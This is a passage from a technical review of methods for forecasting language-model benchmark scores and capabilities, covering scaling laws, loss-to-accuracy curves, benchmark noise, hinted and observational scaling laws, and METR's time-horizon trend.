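A gradual break gives plenty of warning, but the warning before a sharp one is so small that ordinary variation between training runs would probably hide it. Both kinds of break end up having similar effects, and a forecaster whose data stop before the break doesn't know which kind to expect.

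The PassUntil experiments suggest one way such a break could arise. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, success rates rose faster and faster compared with the usual formula. The team proved that having several steps in a task would produce the opposite effect, because the hardest step eventually slows progress. The team suggested instead that a model might contain more than one method for a task, with a better method overtaking a worse one as the model grows.

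Suppose a model can do a task by shallow pattern-matching or by a general method, and its success rate is that of whichever works better:

| Scale | Pattern-matching | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 54% |

A forecaster with results from the first two scales would predict about 5% at the last scale, because the general method has hardly affected the score so far. Measuring the total more precisely would not help much. The forecaster would have to find out how the model reached its rare successes. The team's only evidence for this explanation is that a formula with two methods fitted the curves better, and the team describes its own test as superficial.

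Broken power laws and misleading scoring rules are compatible explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, likewise concludes that scoring rules explain some reported cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

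Some of those changes occurred during a single training run, so they don't directly show what happens between a smaller finished model and a larger one. According to the review, it is also an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump remains under a different scoring rule, prompt or selection of examples, then looking for a mechanism that could cause it. These checks can show whether a jump is real, but only after it has been observed.

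## Predicting benchmark scores from small models

If small models already do better than chance on a benchmark, forecasters can try to predict a larger model's score as well as its loss. In most recent attempts, they first predict the larger model's loss from its scale, then use a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval pass rate directly from compute, and a team at Apple returned to this one-step approach in 2025.

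### From scale to loss, and from loss to accuracy

The first step uses a scaling law like those of OpenAI and DeepMind. Some teams predict the loss on ordinary text, and others predict the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. The second step usually relies on an S-shaped curve, because weak models all score near chance, strong models all score near the maximum, and scores rise fastest in between:

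accuracy = floor + span / (1 + e^(k × (loss − midpoint)))

The floor is the score from guessing, the span is the difference between the floor and the highest achievable score, and the midpoint is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two. The constant k sets how steep the curve is.

At the midpoint, accuracy changes by span × k/4 for each unit of loss. On a test with four options per question, the floor is 25% and the span is 75 points. If k is 10, the slope is 187.5 points per unit, so an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the predicted accuracy by almost 4 points. Loss varies by about 0.02 between otherwise identical training runs, so even the best possible prediction of loss could put the accuracy forecast off by about 4 points.

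The table shows this curve with its midpoint at a loss of 1.0, next to another curve with a lower maximum.

| Loss | Accuracy, if the maximum is 100% | Gain if loss falls by another 0.02 | Accuracy, if the maximum is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 26.3% | 0.3 points | 26.3% |
| 1.2 | 33.9% | 1.7 points | 32.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 3.7 points | 48.9% |
| 0.8 | 91.1% | 1.5 points | 57.9% |
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 0.2 points | 59.7% |

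The two curves differ by only about one point down to a loss of 1.2, but by 39 points at a loss of 0.6. A forecaster whose best small model has a loss of 1.2 can't tell which curve is right, even with a perfect forecast of the larger model's loss.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested a two-step method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three large text datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Many were "over-trained", meaning trained on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

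For the second step, the team used a simpler curve:

average error = c − d × e^(−g × loss)

Here c, d and g are constants. This curve resembles the lower part of the S-curve, where accuracy is starting to rise, but it doesn't level off at the top.

The team did not try to predict all 46 tasks in its collection. It averaged 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. It then predicted the average for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as all the runs in the fit together. These were the errors, as a percentage of the measured error rate:

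| Training data | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of a task's questions wrong, a forecast with an 80% error predicts either 54% or 6%. Such a forecast is useless for that task, even though the forecast of the average is excellent.

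Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 17 tasks had unrelated errors of similar size, the error in their average would typically be about a quarter as large (1/√17). That reduction is too small to turn errors of 5% to 26% into 0.05%, so the RedPajama result was probably partly luck. The same method was off by 3.6% for an over-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The second step also needed larger models than the first. Gadre and colleagues used five small models to predict the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.7%. To predict its average score, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which multiplied the compute by about 11. Without that model, the error in the RedPajama forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Small models may be enough to estimate the loss trend but cover too little of the second curve.

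Researchers at Ai2 tried to predict scores on individual tasks with a model ladder, a series of small models trained with one recipe at increasing scale. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used 1% of the targets' compute. On four multiple-choice tasks, the two-step predictions were within 2 points of the measured accuracy for both targets. On four others, they were off by 6.9 points on average, often because the scores fluctuated more. Predictions tended to get worse when the team used less compute and fewer models.

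### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

The Apple study, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leaves out loss altogether. The team carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, it first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

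rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

It then fitted a power law to the logarithm of this score:

−log(rescaled score) = A × compute^(−α)

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with four options, and a model with ten times the compute scores 55%. Their rescaled scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and the negative logarithms of those scores are 1.61 and 0.92. If compute increases by another factor of 6.7, the power law gives a negative logarithm of 0.58, which corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.56 and an accuracy of 67%. The law also produces an S-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it has only two constants to fit.

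The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP that used 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K's maths problems. The team also compared one-step and two-step methods on the same data:

| Method | Variation explained in the fitted runs | Average error on larger runs |
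|---|---|---|
| One step, power law | 98.6% | 1.5 points |
| One step, power law with a break | 99.3% | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 94.3% | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 97.4% | 4.7 points |

The law with a break, which has more constants, fitted the known runs best but predicted the larger runs slightly less accurately than the simple power law. But when the team tested all 12 benchmarks individually, each of these two laws had the smaller error on six.

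The Apple team attributes the two-step methods' larger errors to compounding, since the second curve amplifies mistakes in the predicted loss. This is plausible because an S-curve can be steep. However, the team implemented the two-step methods itself and tested them over a fairly short extrapolation. Ai2's ladder models used only a hundredth of the targets' compute, so the two studies don't show which method would do better over an extrapolation that long.

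Under the direct law, a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. Many benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so the team also offers a version with a lower maximum. Another version, for models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, replaces the compute term with separate terms for parameters and tokens, much like the Chinchilla formula without its floor. This version's average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points.

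The team found that each benchmark has a compute threshold below which extrapolation is unreliable, so they dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The law can predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

### Why one study found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases

A few months before the Apple study, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the 104 models that Gadre's team had trained. They looked at all 46 tasks one at a time and sorted them into six kinds:

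| Kind of scaling | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score closely follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves, but very unevenly |
| Trendless | No trend is visible |
| Breakthrough | The score stays low, then rises along an S-curve |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The paper shows graphs for every task but gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might classify borderline cases differently.

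Breakthrough scaling is the most important category for interpreting the 39%. These tasks follow an S-curve, which two-step forecasters commonly use, but Lourie and colleagues counted them as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. A forecaster with models on the rising part might predict some of them well. The 39% therefore measures how often a near-straight trend appeared in one set of experiments, not how often forecasts succeed in general.

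This finding is compatible with the good results of Gadre's team and the Apple team, because the three studies tested different things on different tasks. Gadre's team predicted an average over 17 tasks, chosen because small models could do them. Lourie's team classified one of these tasks, a test of everyday knowledge called Commonsense QA, as nonmonotonic, but an average can be predictable even when some of the tasks in it are not.

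The Apple team predicted scores on individual benchmarks, but it chose 12 popular ones and ignored scores near chance. Its largest models also used about six times as much training compute as the largest from Gadre's team, so they had progressed further on difficult tasks. A developer can expect predictions like Apple's after selecting suitable benchmarks and using scores well above chance, but should expect something closer to the 39% after picking a task without checking.

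Small differences in procedure can also change the kind of scaling. Lourie's team compared the results of Gadre's team with those from DataDecide, Ai2's collection of models trained on different datasets. The two projects had ten tasks in common, and three of them showed clearly different trends:

- On Commonsense QA, scores changed direction in one project and followed a clean trend in the other. The projects had used different numbers of answer options.
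- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models showed no trend, because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend emerged among the more varied models of Gadre's team.
- On MMLU, scores improved in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly.

The projects also differed in model design, prompts and the number of solved examples, so the comparison doesn't show what caused each change. Lourie's team excluded another task, Social IQA, because one version of the testing software contained wrong answers. Anyone forecasting from that version's scores would have been predicting how often models matched those wrong answers.

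Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might make scores easier to predict. For now, they advise researchers to plot the results for each task and check the errors of the fit before relying on it.

### How conclusions depend on the data

Researchers comparing models trained on different data have to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of that text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues showed this with models trained on either C4 or RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the team measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when the team used computer code instead. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with C4 as the common text, but the C4 models looked much better with code.

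Only the horizontal axis of the graph had changed, while the models and their scores stayed the same. C4 is filtered English web text, so a model trained on it probably has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code as a model that has seen more code. It therefore looks unusually good at English tasks compared with other models that have the same loss on code.

The training data also affect which benchmarks a developer can predict. Apple's main mixture was 15% code and 10% mathematics. Models the team trained on C4 alone did no better than chance on coding and maths benchmarks. The direct law still fitted the eight other benchmarks where these models clearly beat chance. A developer who changes the mixture therefore needs new measurements, even if the same formula works.

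Loss predicts benchmark scores much better when the training data stay fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities if they have the same loss, whatever their size, design or training settings. Du and colleagues had also found that models of different sizes did about equally well at equal loss.

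This suggests a way to choose between designs without predicting benchmark scores. If one design reaches every loss with less compute, it should also reach every capability with less compute, even if nobody knows which capability comes with which loss. The team used this method to compare transformers that had normalisation layers before each main operation with transformers that had them after. These layers keep the numbers inside a transformer within a manageable range. On a few benchmarks that small models could do, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both designs, so the team could judge them by loss alone. Placing the layers before each operation was better over the range of sizes the team tested.

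The check covered only a few easy tasks, so the evidence for harder abilities comes mostly from the earlier work. The approach also fails when a developer is choosing what data to train on, which is one of the most common decisions. When the data changes, loss no longer predicts capability, so the developer has to rely on benchmark scores, which are harder to predict.

Even comparing losses requires careful tuning of small models. For models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore find a good setting about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A two-step forecast that starts from poorly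 tuned small models carries the resulting errors into its second step.

### Noise in benchmark scores

A model's score can rise and fall late in training even when the model is hardly improving. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects predictions on 30 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints (versions saved during training). A forecaster who tested only the final checkpoint would get a somewhat arbitrary score.

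The team defined two quantities:

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / their average

signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / average score

A benchmark's signal is the spread in scores among models trained with similar compute, for example on different datasets. Its noise is how much each score fluctuates. A good benchmark for choosing between these models needs a high ratio of signal to noise. Suppose models score between 40% and 44% on one benchmark, and each score fluctuates by about 2 points. On another, they score between 40% and 42%, but each score fluctuates by only 0.2 points. The second benchmark separates the models less, but its ranking is much more trustworthy because its ratio is about 10, compared with about 2 for the first.

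Heineman and colleagues tested this with models that Ai2 had trained on 25 different datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at about 1 billion parameters. A benchmark's ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with the share of pairs it ranked correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted which benchmarks would give consistent rankings.

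The noise in the large model's own results matters most for predicting its score. The team used a ladder to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Across the 30 benchmarks, the correlation between noise and prediction error was 0.65, so differences in noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error. The rest must have other causes, such as a poor formula or too few small models.

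Noise also limits how much credit an accurate forecast deserves. If a model's score moves by 2 points between its last checkpoints, a forecast within 0.1 points of the final score came that close by luck. A larger test doesn't necessarily help, because the model itself still changes between checkpoints. The team found that some benchmarks had a better signal-to-noise ratio with a tenth of their questions.

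One remedy is to average a model's scores over several checkpoints. Doing this for the small models improved predictions on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Another is to remove noisy parts of a benchmark. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios ranked models more reliably than all 57 together. Errors in the questions may explain some of the noise. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

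The team's most effective remedy was to replace accuracy with the loss on correct answers, measured in bits per byte of text. These are some of its prediction errors for the 13-billion-parameter model, using models with up to 1 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Error for the usual score | Error for loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
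| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Predictions improved on 73% of the benchmarks but got much worse in the last two rows. But the two columns measure different things. A developer who wants to know how many MBPP programs the model will get right still has to convert loss into accuracy, which brings back the second step and its errors.

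### Letting a neural network make the forecast

Because scores follow so many different curves, forecasters could train a neural network to extrapolate them instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* with NeuNeu, a network of 19.5 million parameters. They trained it on records of 144 DataDecide training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks.

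NeuNeu takes as input a model's scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to about 256,000 individual tokens of text. These probabilities contain information that is lost in an average. For example, a model with a penalty of 1 on every token has the same average loss as a model with a penalty of 0 on half the tokens and 2 on the rest, even though the two have learned quite different things.

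In tests, NeuNeu used the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores over the other 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that maps loss to accuracy. The S-curve did worse even though it used the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

But NeuNeu had an advantage too, because it received earlier scores from the run it was predicting, while the S-curve used only loss and constants fitted to other runs. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of NeuNeu that received past scores but no information about loss. On the ten benchmarks with separately listed results, the average error was 3.6 points for the S-curve, 2.1 for this version and 1.8 for the full network. Most of the improvement therefore came from the earlier scores, and the token probabilities added a smaller gain.

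NeuNeu also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the measured scores contained 77.6%. It predicted scores well for models unlike those it was trained on, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, while the S-curve's error was about four times as large on such models as on familiar ones.

This is a different task from predicting a large model's benchmark scores using only small models. A developer can't use NeuNeu in this way until the large run is a fifth complete, and from there it extrapolates at most fivefold in compute. NeuNeu could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to reserve the chips for it.

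### Giving small models hints

All of these methods work poorly when small models score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the benchmark easier in small steps. A model might see the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. They then fit one scaling law to the scores at every combination of compute and help, and use it to predict a larger model's score without help.

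The main part of the law is an S-curve in which compute and hints add together:

accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × hint + c

The full version also allows for a minimum score and a maximum below 100%. In the following invented example, a is 2, b is 10 and c is −8, and the hint is the share of the solution that the model sees.

| Compute | No hint | Half the solution | 80% of the solution |
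|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 27% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 95% | 99.8% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero without hints, so a forecaster would have nothing to extrapolate. With hints, the benefit of ten times the compute is obvious. If the effects add together in this way, the forecaster can estimate *a* from the hinted scores, estimate *b* by comparing different amounts of help, and calculate the 12% in the bottom row.

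van Adrichem and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K with Marin's Delphi models. For this test they used a stronger form of help, in which a second model that had seen the solution influenced each token. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the measured 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² FLOP. Marin had earlier forecast this model's scores by taking the conversion from loss to accuracy from other developers' models, because its own small models were all at chance.

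The team also tried four families of chatbots on competition mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Across these tests and the Delphi ones, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method did worst when a curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score close to 100% for the largest one, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

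All of the large models already existed, so none of these forecasts was an advance prediction. Delphi was the only true ladder, since the chatbot families had gone through post-training and their models may differ in more than size. Even on Delphi, the accuracy depended on averaging several training runs at each small scale. With one run per scale, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

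The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the type of hint. When van Adrichem's team showed the Delphi models parts of the written solution, one way of hiding the rest made the forecasts too low and another made them too high, so the team averaged the two. Help from a second model worked better on Delphi but gave poor forecasts for the chatbots, where the helper came from the same family and its output sometimes openly mentioned the hint.

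Every form of hinting the team tested also needs a reliable worked solution for each problem. Developers have these for school mathematics but may struggle to get them for problems at the limit of what people or existing models can solve.

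## Predicting from other developers' published models

Most people outside the large AI companies can't afford to train a series of models, but they can look up the benchmark scores of hundreds of models that others have released and plot those scores against compute, release dates or other scores. These models cover a huge range of scale. However, they also differ in design, data and post-training, so it is harder to tell what caused an improvement.

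### Observational scaling laws

Compute is a poor common measure for models from different developers, because some get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked around this by measuring each model's general capability from its scores on standard benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

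1. **Collect scores.** The team gathered results for 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The models came from 21 families, each a series of sizes from one developer.
2. **Reduce them to a few numbers.** The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best account for the differences between models. One sum, to which every benchmark contributed positively, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.
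3. **Relate these numbers to compute.** Within a family, each capability number rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line's height and slope differ between families.
4. **Predict a harder task.** The team fitted an S-curve from the three capability numbers to the score on the task.

In symbols, the last two steps are:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(compute), with a and b fitted separately for each family

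accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + c

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the three capability numbers, and the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and the constant c are fitted for each task.

The third step also allows a direct comparison of model families. If x is the logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the first capability number is about 0.52x − 0.92 for Meta's LLaMA 2 models and 0.43x − 0.52 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOP would have a value of 0.34, and a LLaMA 2 model would need about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP to match it.

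To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They included four BIG-bench tasks that other researchers had called emergent. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in points of normalised score:

| Task | Predicted from capability numbers | Predicted from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
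| Subtracting 3-digit numbers | 11 | 25 |
| Multiplying 2-digit numbers | 10 | 35 |

The team also predicted how well chatbots would act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. For GPT-4 and Claude 2, the typical error on a benchmark called AgentBench was about 1.5 points, although every model used to fit the prediction had scored much lower than those two. On another benchmark, AgentBoard, the error for GPT-4 was about 6 points.

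OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, so the team predicted GPT-4's scores on harder benchmarks from its scores on easier ones. This is useful when the harder benchmarks are expensive to run, but nobody could have done it before GPT-4 existed. To forecast an untrained model, an outsider would have to extend the trend from earlier models in the same family to a larger compute budget and assume that the developer kept the same training recipe.

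The predictions also depend on the choice of three capability numbers. When Ruan and colleagues predicted GSM8K scores for models that wrote out their reasoning, using four numbers instead of three roughly halved the mean squared error on the models used in the fit but made it about six times as large on the stronger, held-out models. They chose three partly because it worked best in most of their tests, so the held-out models had some influence on the method.

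The same study addresses this problem with a registered test. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them after four months. By September it had results for 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still predicted the four BIG-bench tasks well and did better than formulas based on compute, though predictions for GSM8K without written reasoning were somewhat off. But the inputs were again the new models' scores on easier benchmarks.

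### What a compute budget can achieve

A developer setting a budget may care more about what a well-made model could achieve than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this achievable performance from about 5,000 existing sets of results and 2,400 models they tested themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that about 98% of models with a given pretraining budget should fall below.

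The team fitted a curve that only about one model in 50 exceeds, whereas ordinary curve fitting would pass through the middle of the scores. To do this, they used a penalty 49 times as large for a score one point above the curve as for a score one point below it, which pushes the curve up. They preferred this to the single best score because a few models had implausibly good results.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, the curves give these attainable scores:

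| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (difficult BIG-bench tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested how long such estimates stay accurate by fitting curves to models from one period and checking them on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The test was fairly lenient, since a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. It also covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it doesn't show whether the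 curves hold for larger amounts.

Mathematics was the clearest exception. The attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the period the data covers, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 54% in the table is probably far too low for current methods.

Post-training may explain part of the difference. Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Pretraining compute therefore predicts what a model can know better than it predicts how well the model will solve problems after further training.

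### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions similar to those in the test. This differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions leak into the training data. Training on similar questions is legitimate and may make the model more useful, but it distorts comparisons if some models have had much more of it than others.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that newer models did better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at equal pretraining compute. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data, this advantage largely disappeared. Fine-tuning also caused abilities to appear in smaller models, so an ability that looks emergent at one scale may appear at a much smaller scale in models that have trained on similar questions.

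Suppose an old model scores 40% on a benchmark and a new one trained with the same compute scores 55%, but both score 58% after the same fine-tuning on the task. Someone who saw only the first two scores would credit the new model's developer with a better pretraining recipe. Observational scaling laws are prone to this error because they use benchmark scores to measure underlying capability. Fine-tuning every model removes much of the distortion, but it measures how good each model could become at the task, not how good it already is, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

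Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower distortions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. If its questions had leaked, models released afterwards should have done better on it than expected from their scores on an older mathematics test. They found a small shift in that direction among 90 models, but it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Their comparison would not detect general practice in competition mathematics, because that would raise both scores.

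### Following an expert's solution

A benchmark score records whether a model solved a problem, but not how close it came. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) got more information by giving models an expert's worked solution and measuring how well the models predicted each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still predict the right next step.

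The team recorded ten quantities for every token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. It averaged them in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain. This produced 80 "proxy metrics", which the team used for three kinds of prediction:

- **Ranking models.** The team ranked 18 models from six families on difficult benchmarks that it had not used to choose the metrics. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.
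- **Choosing data.** Using small models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, the best metric put more than 85% of pairs of datasets in the right order. To do equally well with benchmark scores, the small models needed about 10,000 times as much compute.
- **Forecasting a training run.** From the first 80,000 steps of one model's pretraining, the team predicted its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute.

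Loss or compute still gave the better forecast on five of the ten benchmarks in the last test. That test followed a single 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that the metrics can predict a larger model's performance. The best metric varied by use, and Patel and colleagues have not tested the method on agents. Outsiders can apply it to openly released models, but companies usually don't reveal all the token probabilities of their private ones.

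### Joining different benchmarks

Any one benchmark can distinguish models only over part of the range of ability. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method similar to the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so that:

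score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Results from models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on one scale. Suppose both slopes are 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a hard test, which means its capability is one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model B has no score on the easy test but scores 73% on the hard one, which puts its capability at 4 on the same scale.

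In practice, Epoch fits all the values together. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so twice the index does not mean twice the capability. A single number also hides differences between models that are good at different things. The first of Ruan's capability numbers left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

A high index score doesn't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index.

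### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more concrete scale, the time a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation works like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, using estimates where it has no reliable measurements.
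2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits an S-curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and s the steepness of the curve, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

For an agent with a horizon of five hours and a steepness of 1, this gives:

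| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 75 minutes | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR hires are new to each project, so a task that takes them five hours might take an experienced employee much less time. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded, which makes them tidier than most jobs.

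### How quickly the horizon has grown

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the trend in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was only a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

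METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR updated its tasks again in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

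| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first set of tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, first set of tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, second set of tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, second set of tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Faisal, on the November 2026 update | Recent models | About 110 days | 10 times |

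Small differences in doubling time become large differences in a forecast. In late 2025 the longest horizon on the second set of tasks was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending that horizon by a year with METR's three estimated doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days gives about 19, 37 and 93 hours. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly 40 hours. The 131-day estimate, based on the trend since 2023, would have given a very close forecast. But METR had published all three estimates by January 2026, and the data didn't show which one to use.

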